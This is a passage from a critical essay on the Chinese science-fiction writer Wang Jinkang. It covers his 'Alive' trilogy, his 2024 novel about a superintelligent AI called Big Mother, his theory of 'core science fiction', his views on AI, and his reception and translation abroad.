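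Zhao reads the novel as a reply to *Ant Life*, which had left open whether an altruistic or a selfish society does better in the long run. Wang answers with the "circle of symbiosis", a group of living things that depend on one another. Morality within the circle means kindness, altruism and harmony, while creatures outside it behave selfishly and compete. In his view, evil drives civilisation forward, and good keeps order within each circle.

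This theory has considerable merit as an account of how cooperation evolves. The cells of a body and the bees in a hive cooperate because they live or die together. The theory is less useful as a guide to conduct. People belong to many circles at once, and two countries may trade with each other while preparing for war. People can also use the theory to excuse almost any cruelty to those a group has decided it does not need.

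God is the hardest case for the theory. He helped the creatures of Earth when his people did not depend on them, and later sided with them against his own kind. Even if thousands of years of care brought him into humanity's circle, as Wang could reply, his kindness came first and created that circle, so the theory has to allow for goodness that begins outside it. Wang had said something close to this about "Seeds of Mercury", where he hoped that human love could reach other civilisations. By 2011 he had become more pessimistic about the sacrifices such love would require.

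### The "Alive" trilogy and a last novel

Wang's largest project was a trilogy about humanity's survival in a universe that turns hostile. *The "Past" of History and the "Future" of Science Fiction* (Zhang Taiqi, 2021) lists the three novels as *Escaping the Mother Universe* (2013), 天父地母 ("Father Heaven, Mother Earth", 2016) and 宇宙晶卵 (*The Crystal Egg of the Universe*, 2019). The second is the prize-winner that Locus lists as *Mother Heaven and Father Earth*, which reverses "father" and "mother". The trilogy shares the title "Alive" with Wang's 2008 story about a shrinking universe. Yu Hua's famous novel about one man's endurance through decades of misfortune, known in English as *To Live*, has the same Chinese title.

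Yu Hua writes about an individual, whereas Wang writes about the human species. According to Xu, the trilogy explores how people should live when a cosmic disaster is coming, whether escape to a new planet would really save them, and whether their descendants might, in the very distant future, go to war with the world their ancestors came from. In 宇宙晶卵, a fleet that has left Earth travels faster than light in search of the centre of the universe, with young explorers among its crew. Wang drew on "Seeds of Mercury" and another story, 母亲 ("Mother"), for this volume.

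The obvious comparison is with Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels, which depict the universe as a "dark forest" where any civilisation that reveals itself risks destruction. Zhang Taiqi finds Wang's treatment of the end of the world warmer than Liu's, but thinks this warmth creates a gap between Wang's ideas and his plots. The criticism also applies to *The Cross*, in which Wang's theory favours the species but his plot keeps returning to a scarred girl.

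In May 2019, *People's Literature* printed 宇宙晶卵, the first science-fiction novel in the journal's 70 years. It had run shorter science fiction before, including the Tong Enzheng story that began the boom of 1978. The book edition launched in Chengdu on 1 December, and Wang told the Yangcheng Evening News that it would be his last novel. He had begun it at about 70, his memory was getting worse, and he found the work increasingly beyond him. He felt he had already put his view of the world into his novels. He left open the possibility of short stories, which he thought depend more on inspiration and an ingenious idea.

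Critics took Wang at his word, and Xu said in 2022 that Wang had stopped writing. Guo (2022), in *中国式伦理价值观与科幻叙事*, called the trilogy a splendid close to his career and suggested that it marked, to some extent, the end of a kind of Chinese science fiction full of idealism and moral passion.

### *Xing Ge San Die*

In 2024 Wang published another novel, 行歌三叠 (roughly "A Walking Song in Three Refrains"). Zhang Rui, who covered the 2026 symposium on Wang's work, reports that the novel was expanded from a novella from more than 20 years earlier, but does not name the novella. Wang's habit of expanding stories may have made it easier to return to novels, since he did not have to start a long book from nothing.

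Peng (2026) gives the fullest account of the plot in *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗*. In the future, a superintelligent AI called Big Mother looks after humanity. She is perfectly rational, controls everything and has built a supposedly perfect world. People live in comfort and slowly lose the desire to strive and their sense that life has a point.

Ge Liang travels back 300 years from this world in a time machine. The machine malfunctions, and he becomes a "quantum ghost", somewhere between existing and not existing. He can watch people and have feelings about them, but nobody can perceive him and he cannot affect anything. By this time he has a wife and a son. Big Mother offers to take him back to the future and rebuild him, but he would lose his memories of loving his wife. He refuses and stays to watch over his family. When a car accident is about to kill his son, he reassembles his body by force of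 will and prevents it.

Peng regards both scenes as victories for free will over technology. The refusal is a much stronger example than the rescue. Ge Liang understands the offer, knows that the alternative is a lonely half-existence, and turns it down for a reason of his own. The rescue is moving, but a father who acts on instinct to save his child is hardly choosing at all. It is also hard to see how willpower could repair a quantum accident, which is a surprising lapse for a writer as particular about science as Wang.

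Big Mother is a more interesting ruler because Ge Liang could refuse her offer. She does not need to force people to do anything. If she arranges life so well that nobody wants to leave, they are free only in the sense that nothing stops them, and they get little practice in making decisions that matter. Peng compares these people with the passengers in the animated film *WALL-E*, who have let robots do everything and can barely move. Liu sees Big Mother as more than a warning. He thinks the novel offers world science fiction a different kind of story about AI, both through her and through its Chinese spirit of kinship with all living things and cheerful acceptance of fate.

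Ge Liang's choice, written thirty-one years after Wang's debut, is almost the reverse of the one in "Adam's Return". Adam accepted the chip, but Ge Liang refuses to let Big Mother remake him, even to escape from limbo.

The novel also follows migrants to another planet. Their transport can carry only living things, so they have to arrive without tools, books or clothes, and they bring human knowledge tattooed on their skin. Tattoo ink is not alive either, and a human body has room for only a few pages, but the image suits a book about a machine that does everything for people, because these travellers have to carry their civilisation themselves.

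In March 2026, *Xing Ge San Die* took first place among full-length novels at the fourth Science Fiction Planet Competition, held during that year's China Science Fiction Convention.

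## His stated views and his standing in Chinese science fiction

Wang has long said he writes by intuition, according to Zhao, but he also has a theory of what science fiction is and why it needs science. He published it in June 2011 as 漫谈核心科幻 (roughly "Notes on Core Science Fiction"), in a journal about science communication. He also presented it that year to a panel of experts advising on a book about the best Chinese science fiction of the past century. According to the critic Wang Weiying's (2011) account of the meeting, *《百年科幻小说精品赏析》专家研讨会纪要*, Wang Jinkang first proposed the idea there.

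### Core science fiction

Wang does not try to define science fiction strictly, because it shades into fantasy, detective stories, horror and literary fiction. He borrows the mathematical idea of a fuzzy set, whose members can belong to it to different degrees, and calls the works that belong most fully "core science fiction". He suggests a degree of membership above 0.8 as a rough threshold, though nobody could actually measure this.

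In his account, core works have three features:

1. Science is itself part of the beauty of the work, through either its ideas or its machines.
2. The writer describes even impossible events in a rational and scientific spirit. Wang takes this formula from John W. Campbell, the American magazine editor.
3. The writer uses methods peculiar to the genre, such as an original scientific premise, a free choice of time and place, and humanity as a whole for a hero. The science is broadly correct, so readers pick some of it up and come to respect science.

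Wang thinks the premise matters most, and that it should be new and drive the plot. He checks whether it drives the plot by imagining the story without it. In one story by He Hongwei, a girl loves two men "at the same time", in the way that a computer divides its time between tasks, and the plot wouldn't work without that idea. Another of He's stories, 伤心者 ("The Heartbroken"), involves an imaginary mathematical theory, but Wang thinks the plot would work just as well without it, so he leaves the story outside the core.

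Ideally the premise should also be "scientifically correct", by which Wang means that it fits accepted knowledge and scientific logic and that modern science cannot refute it, even if nobody can confirm it. "The Song of Life", for example, proposes that DNA stores the will to survive in digital form. Biologists have found no such thing, but the idea would be hard to disprove. The faster-than-light fleet in 宇宙晶卵 is harder to defend by this standard. Wang admits that the standard is demanding and does not require every core work to meet it, since science fiction is ultimately literature. He lists *The Cross* among the works that do meet it, though critics of its medical ideas would dispute that.

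The test is also easier to pass with some premises than with others, because a precise claim about viruses can turn out to be wrong, while nobody can refute a claim about matter that no experiment can examine. In 2011 The World of Chinese quoted Wang as saying that if a theory "can't be proven, it should be disproven". This is almost the opposite of the test in his essay and is probably a mistranslation.

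Core science fiction is close to what people usually call hard science fiction, but Wang includes *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, Walter Miller's novel about monks who preserve scientific knowledge after a nuclear war. He excludes *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Slaughterhouse-Five* and *Lord of the Flies*. He counts most of his own work as core, along with most of Liu Cixin's and He Hongwei's, but excludes most of Han Song's. Wang dislikes the terms "hard" and "soft" because they suggest two equal halves. In his view there is more soft science fiction, but the core gives the genre its skeleton.

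Wang insists that core works are no better than others, but he argues that the genre needs at least a small number of good ones to avoid dissolving into fantasy and other kinds of fiction. These positions are consistent, though he still implies some ranking when he describes new writers who use science as a dazzling prop and whose stories are becoming magical and hollow. He does not blame them individually, and he thinks keeping the balance is mainly a job for editors, critics and publishers.

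The theory also proposes a way to settle the dispute of 1979 to 1983 over whether science fiction belonged to science or to literature. Wang credits the writers of the 1990s with freeing the genre by insisting that it was literature and did not have to teach correct science. He wants to keep that freedom for the genre as a whole and give the educational role to core works. He argues that people who praise science fiction for teaching young people to think scientifically are really talking about core works, and that demanding the same of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would be like forcing a rooster to lay eggs.

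This was a useful argument to make to people whose job was promoting science. Wang Weiying reports that at the 2011 meeting, Yao Haijun of Science Fiction World called science fiction the best advertisement for popular science and said the industry needed government support.

Wang has since made the standard stricter. In the essay, the science has to be "basically correct", but Zhang quotes him at the September 2026 symposium in Beijing as wanting "no flaws in its reasoning or knowledge". Zhang calls the concept a guiding principle of Chinese hard science fiction. It describes what Wang and Liu were already doing, but it is less clear whether it has changed how anyone else writes.

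Wang told Locus in 2024 that engineering had trained him to think "meticulously and agilely", which helped him build plots and keep his scientific ideas coherent. In a 2019 interview with the Yangcheng Evening News, he said that Chinese writers had no less imagination than Western ones but had less information, especially those who, like him, had poor English. He thought they could compete on the philosophy of science but were weaker on technical detail. He added that many younger writers have scientific training.

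### Machines, genes and fate

In 2011 Wang told The World of Chinese, "Someday, computers will surpass human intelligence." He argued that science had shown intelligence to result from complicated combinations of matter, and added that machines were already ahead of the brain in speed and storage. His argument gives a good reason to think that machine intelligence is possible, because it implies that intelligence does not require a brain. It does not show when machines will surpass people, and Wang gave no date.

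The same article quotes several of his characters, whose words are easy to mistake for his. In "The Beekeeper", someone asks whether the 1,400-gram human brain might have limits. An old scientist in "Adam's Return" says he is only building fortifications to protect humanity. A character in *Humanoid*, whom Liu Cixin quotes in a 2023 tribute, expects society to abandon its laws on artificial people one day but wants to build some dams so that the change comes more gently. The recurring image of barriers may well reflect part of Wang's outlook. However, the characters are speaking from their own predicaments, and Adam comes to find the old scientist's resistance ridiculous.

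Wang told the magazine that science fiction is meant to open minds, not to predict the future. In the prologue to *Humanoid*, he hoped that his imagined solutions might help people look a little further ahead, even if nobody ever used them.

By 2019 Wang felt that the future had arrived. He happened to be at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen on the day in November 2018 when news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist there, had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Wang told the Yangcheng Evening News that he had written about genetic alteration more than a decade earlier but had never expected to see it in his lifetime. He said science had reached a critical point where it was changing human beings as well as the world around them, giving artificial intelligence as an example, and concluded that science and the humanities needed to come together. He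 did not say in the interview whether he thought He Jiankui's experiment was wrong.

Zhang reports that AI surprised Wang again, because he had not expected to live to see it advance so fast and become so much a part of daily life. Wang also told the 2026 symposium, "Humanity must strive, but you cannot transcend objective laws." He said science had "to some extent, revived fatalism", which was why his fiction had a desolate undertone, though he always left room for hope. He probably meant that if natural laws govern everything, including minds, there are limits to what human effort can change, which would fit his 2011 remark about intelligence and matter. He did not draw any conclusion from this view about how governments or companies should handle AI.

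His most specific forecast concerns screenwriters. On 25 November 2026 the Guangdong television programme DV现场 posted a video titled *科幻作家王晋康说AI将冲击百万影视人* ("Science-fiction writer Wang Jinkang says AI will hit a million film and TV workers"). According to the caption, which paraphrases him, he thinks AI may have a chance of surpassing human screenwriters within five to ten years, with a considerable impact on the several million people in the industry. The caption's "may" is more cautious than the title's "will".

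It adds that he would rather see AI make a major science-fiction series than the short dramas it was already producing. He had some stake in this, because at the symposium two months earlier he and Liu had unveiled the plaque of a project that will use AI to adapt work by Wang and other writers for the screen.

### From the "Wang Jinkang era" to the collected works

Yao Haijun's phrase "the Wang Jinkang era" has shaped most later accounts of the 1990s. Zhao traces it to an article in the May 2002 issue of Science Fiction World, which also carried a special feature on Wang. Yao was therefore promoting one of his own authors, although Wang's run of Galaxy Awards and Zhao's memories as a reader support his description. The World of Chinese adds that some young readers chose to study engineering at Xi'an Jiaotong University because Wang had gone there, and others took up biology or traditional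 medicine because of his novels.

Zhao says the era ended as Liu Cixin's vast, extravagant stories began to overwhelm Chinese readers in 1999 and Wang's more cerebral work lost some of its hold on them. She thinks this happened because readers liked Liu even more, not because Wang's writing declined, and she places *Ant Life*, *The Cross* and *We, Together* among the high points of his career.

Wang had wanted that kind of success for the genre. He recalled in 2019 that, in about 2004, people had asked him to help persuade Liu to quit his job and write full-time. He told them not to, because nobody could make a living from science fiction. In a 2010 lecture at his old university, he said that a single hit by a Chinese author would give the genre a bright future. By the following spring, Liu's trilogy had sold about 500,000 copies.

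Journalists and critics have since grouped Wang with Liu. The World of Chinese called him one of "three generals", with Liu and Han Song. Xu uses the popular label "four heavenly kings", after the guardian figures in Buddhist temples, which adds He Hongwei under his pen name, He Xi. English-language writers call the same men the "big four". The Yangcheng Evening News described Wang and Liu as a pair of heroes, and the caption of November 2026 describes the two as equally famous. That may be close to the truth among long-standing Chinese fans, but it is plainly wrong of the general public, in China or abroad.

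In April 2023 the Popular Science Press published Wang's collected works in 21 volumes. The newspaper 科普时报 marked the launch with a special page, *用核心科幻做骨架 撑起科幻文学大厦* (2023). On it, the scholar Ma Junfeng writes that 12 volumes contain 22 works of longer fiction, eight contain 90 short stories, and one contains essays. Ma puts Wang's output at more than five million words, while Wang told Locus that the set contains 6.5 million. Chinese publishers count characters as words, so the 7.5 million words of Wang's whole career would be about five million in English.

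The symposium of 27 September 2026 took place at the National Museum of Modern Chinese Literature, which received the 21 volumes and some of his manuscripts. Wang said there that his life would have been worthwhile if even one or two of his works lasted. His other honours include 13 Chinese Nebula Awards and a lifetime achievement award from each of the two prizes. The Chinese Nebula is a prize for science fiction in Chinese and has no connection with the American Nebula Award.

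Liu told the symposium that he belonged to a generation of writers who had grown up reading Wang. He must have meant growing up as a writer, because he was 29 when "Adam's Return" came out. His tribute in the People's Daily followed on 17 November, titled *科幻世界，矗立于坚实大地* ("Science-Fiction Worlds, Standing on Solid Ground"). Liu compares Wang's clear, unadorned prose with Isaac Asimov's but finds in it a realism and a Chinese flavour that Asimov lacks. He likens inventing a world to launching a satellite, which falls back to the ground if it is too slow and disappears into space if it is too fast. He thinks Wang gets the balance right, because readers can walk into his worlds from the one they know.

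Much of the essay repeats what Liu had written for the 2023 special page, sometimes word for word, but the earlier version includes a reservation he later dropped. He observed that in *Escaping the Mother Universe* the survival of the species overrides everything else, so that even polygamy and extreme dictatorship become reasonable. He hoped somebody would write a more optimistic novel about the end of the world, in which people kept their traditional core values.

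Most of the praise comes from people close to Wang or from official bodies. The People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, and Zhang's report on the symposium appeared on a state-run website. Zhao and Liu are fellow writers. Chao Xia, who wrote another of the 2023 tributes, was then deputy head of an institute that later helped launch the AI adaptation project. Anniversary speeches and commemorative pages are unlikely to offer a balanced judgement, though these connections do not make the praise insincere, and Zhao in particular criticises Wang freely.

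### Criticism, and what Wang concedes

Wang accepts many of the criticisms of his work. Zhao finds too many idealistic scientists in it, from the Kong family in "The Song of Life" to Mei Yin in *The Cross*. Wang agrees that his characters lack variety and explains that his main figures are often scientists who live in a world of reason and tend to have bleak inner lives. He has also admitted that his foreign settings are thin.

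Zhao's most serious complaint is about nationalism. She finds in Wang's earlier fiction a sense of China's past suffering, national pride, and a new or reviving great-power outlook. These feelings appeal to Chinese readers but fit poorly in a genre that is supposed to be about humanity as a whole. Wang himself calls nationalism in science fiction "short-legged", meaning that it does not travel far. Zhao thinks he largely corrected the problem after 2001.

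Han Song was kinder about some of the same material. In his review of 替天行道, the story about seeds with a suicide gene, he welcomed a return to the realism, heroism and patriotism of older Chinese science fiction. Wang told Locus in 2024 that science fiction was the most universal kind of literature because it came from science, and that he hoped it could be "a cool breeze" in a tense political atmosphere.

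Xu has reservations about Wang's technique but believes that his thinking has kept him at the front of the field. Wang says that his prose tastes of Chinese sweet potato, a plain country food. He conceded to the Yangcheng Evening News that science fiction is weaker as literature than mainstream writing, partly because most of its authors are men with technical training. He read Chinese literary writers such as Wang Zengqi and Bi Feiyu to improve his ear for language, because translated science fiction was no help. But he also defended the genre's priorities, saying that science-fiction writers often look down on the trivial inner lives that fill mainstream novels and would rather describe something grand.

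### Translation and the Hugo nomination

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Wang "arguably the most overlooked figure" in Chinese science fiction, and says that both older and younger writers have inexplicably overshadowed him in translation despite his huge appeal at home. It lists only one translation of his work, Carlos Rojas's version of "The Reincarnated Giant", published in the Hong Kong journal *Renditions* in 2012.

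Wang told Locus that his shorter fiction had appeared in English, German, Japanese, Italian and Korean, and he named "The Beekeeper", "The Song of Life" and "Heaven's Fire" among the translated stories. "Adam's Return" is in the English anthology *Sinopticon*. His novel *The Cross* has been translated into English as *Pathological*, and *Ant Life* has been translated into German. In 2024 translators were working on Japanese and Italian versions of other books, including 古蜀. Scholarship on his work is also beginning to appear in English. In *Bridging the gap between science and the humanities*, Li Xiang examines four of his novels about the universe and finds that they mix scientific reasoning, fairy-tale plots and compassion.

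Wang's greatest success abroad came in 2024, when his 22-year-old story "Seeds of Mercury" was one of six finalists for best novella at the Hugo Awards, the best-known international prizes for science fiction. It was eligible because it had appeared in English in 2023, and the Hugos treat a first English translation as a new work. The award went to *Thornhedge*, by the American writer T. Kingfisher.

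The nomination is good evidence that Wang has devoted readers, but many of them were probably Chinese. Members of the previous year's World Science Fiction Convention can nominate works for the Hugos, and the 2023 convention was in Chengdu, the home of Science Fiction World. A novella by He Xi was also a finalist. Only members of the 2024 convention in Glasgow could vote on the winner. Locus published its interview with Wang in July 2024, while voting was open, and marked it as sponsored content, so it was partly publicity.

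Wang's neglect abroad is easier to explain than the Encyclopedia suggests. He made his name in the 1990s, long before the success of *The Three-Body Problem* in English led foreign publishers to look for Chinese science fiction. By then they had plenty of younger writers to choose from. He told Locus that foreign publishers usually take the lead in translating his work and that he knows little about it. Some of his best-known stories also rely on American settings that American readers would find hard to believe.
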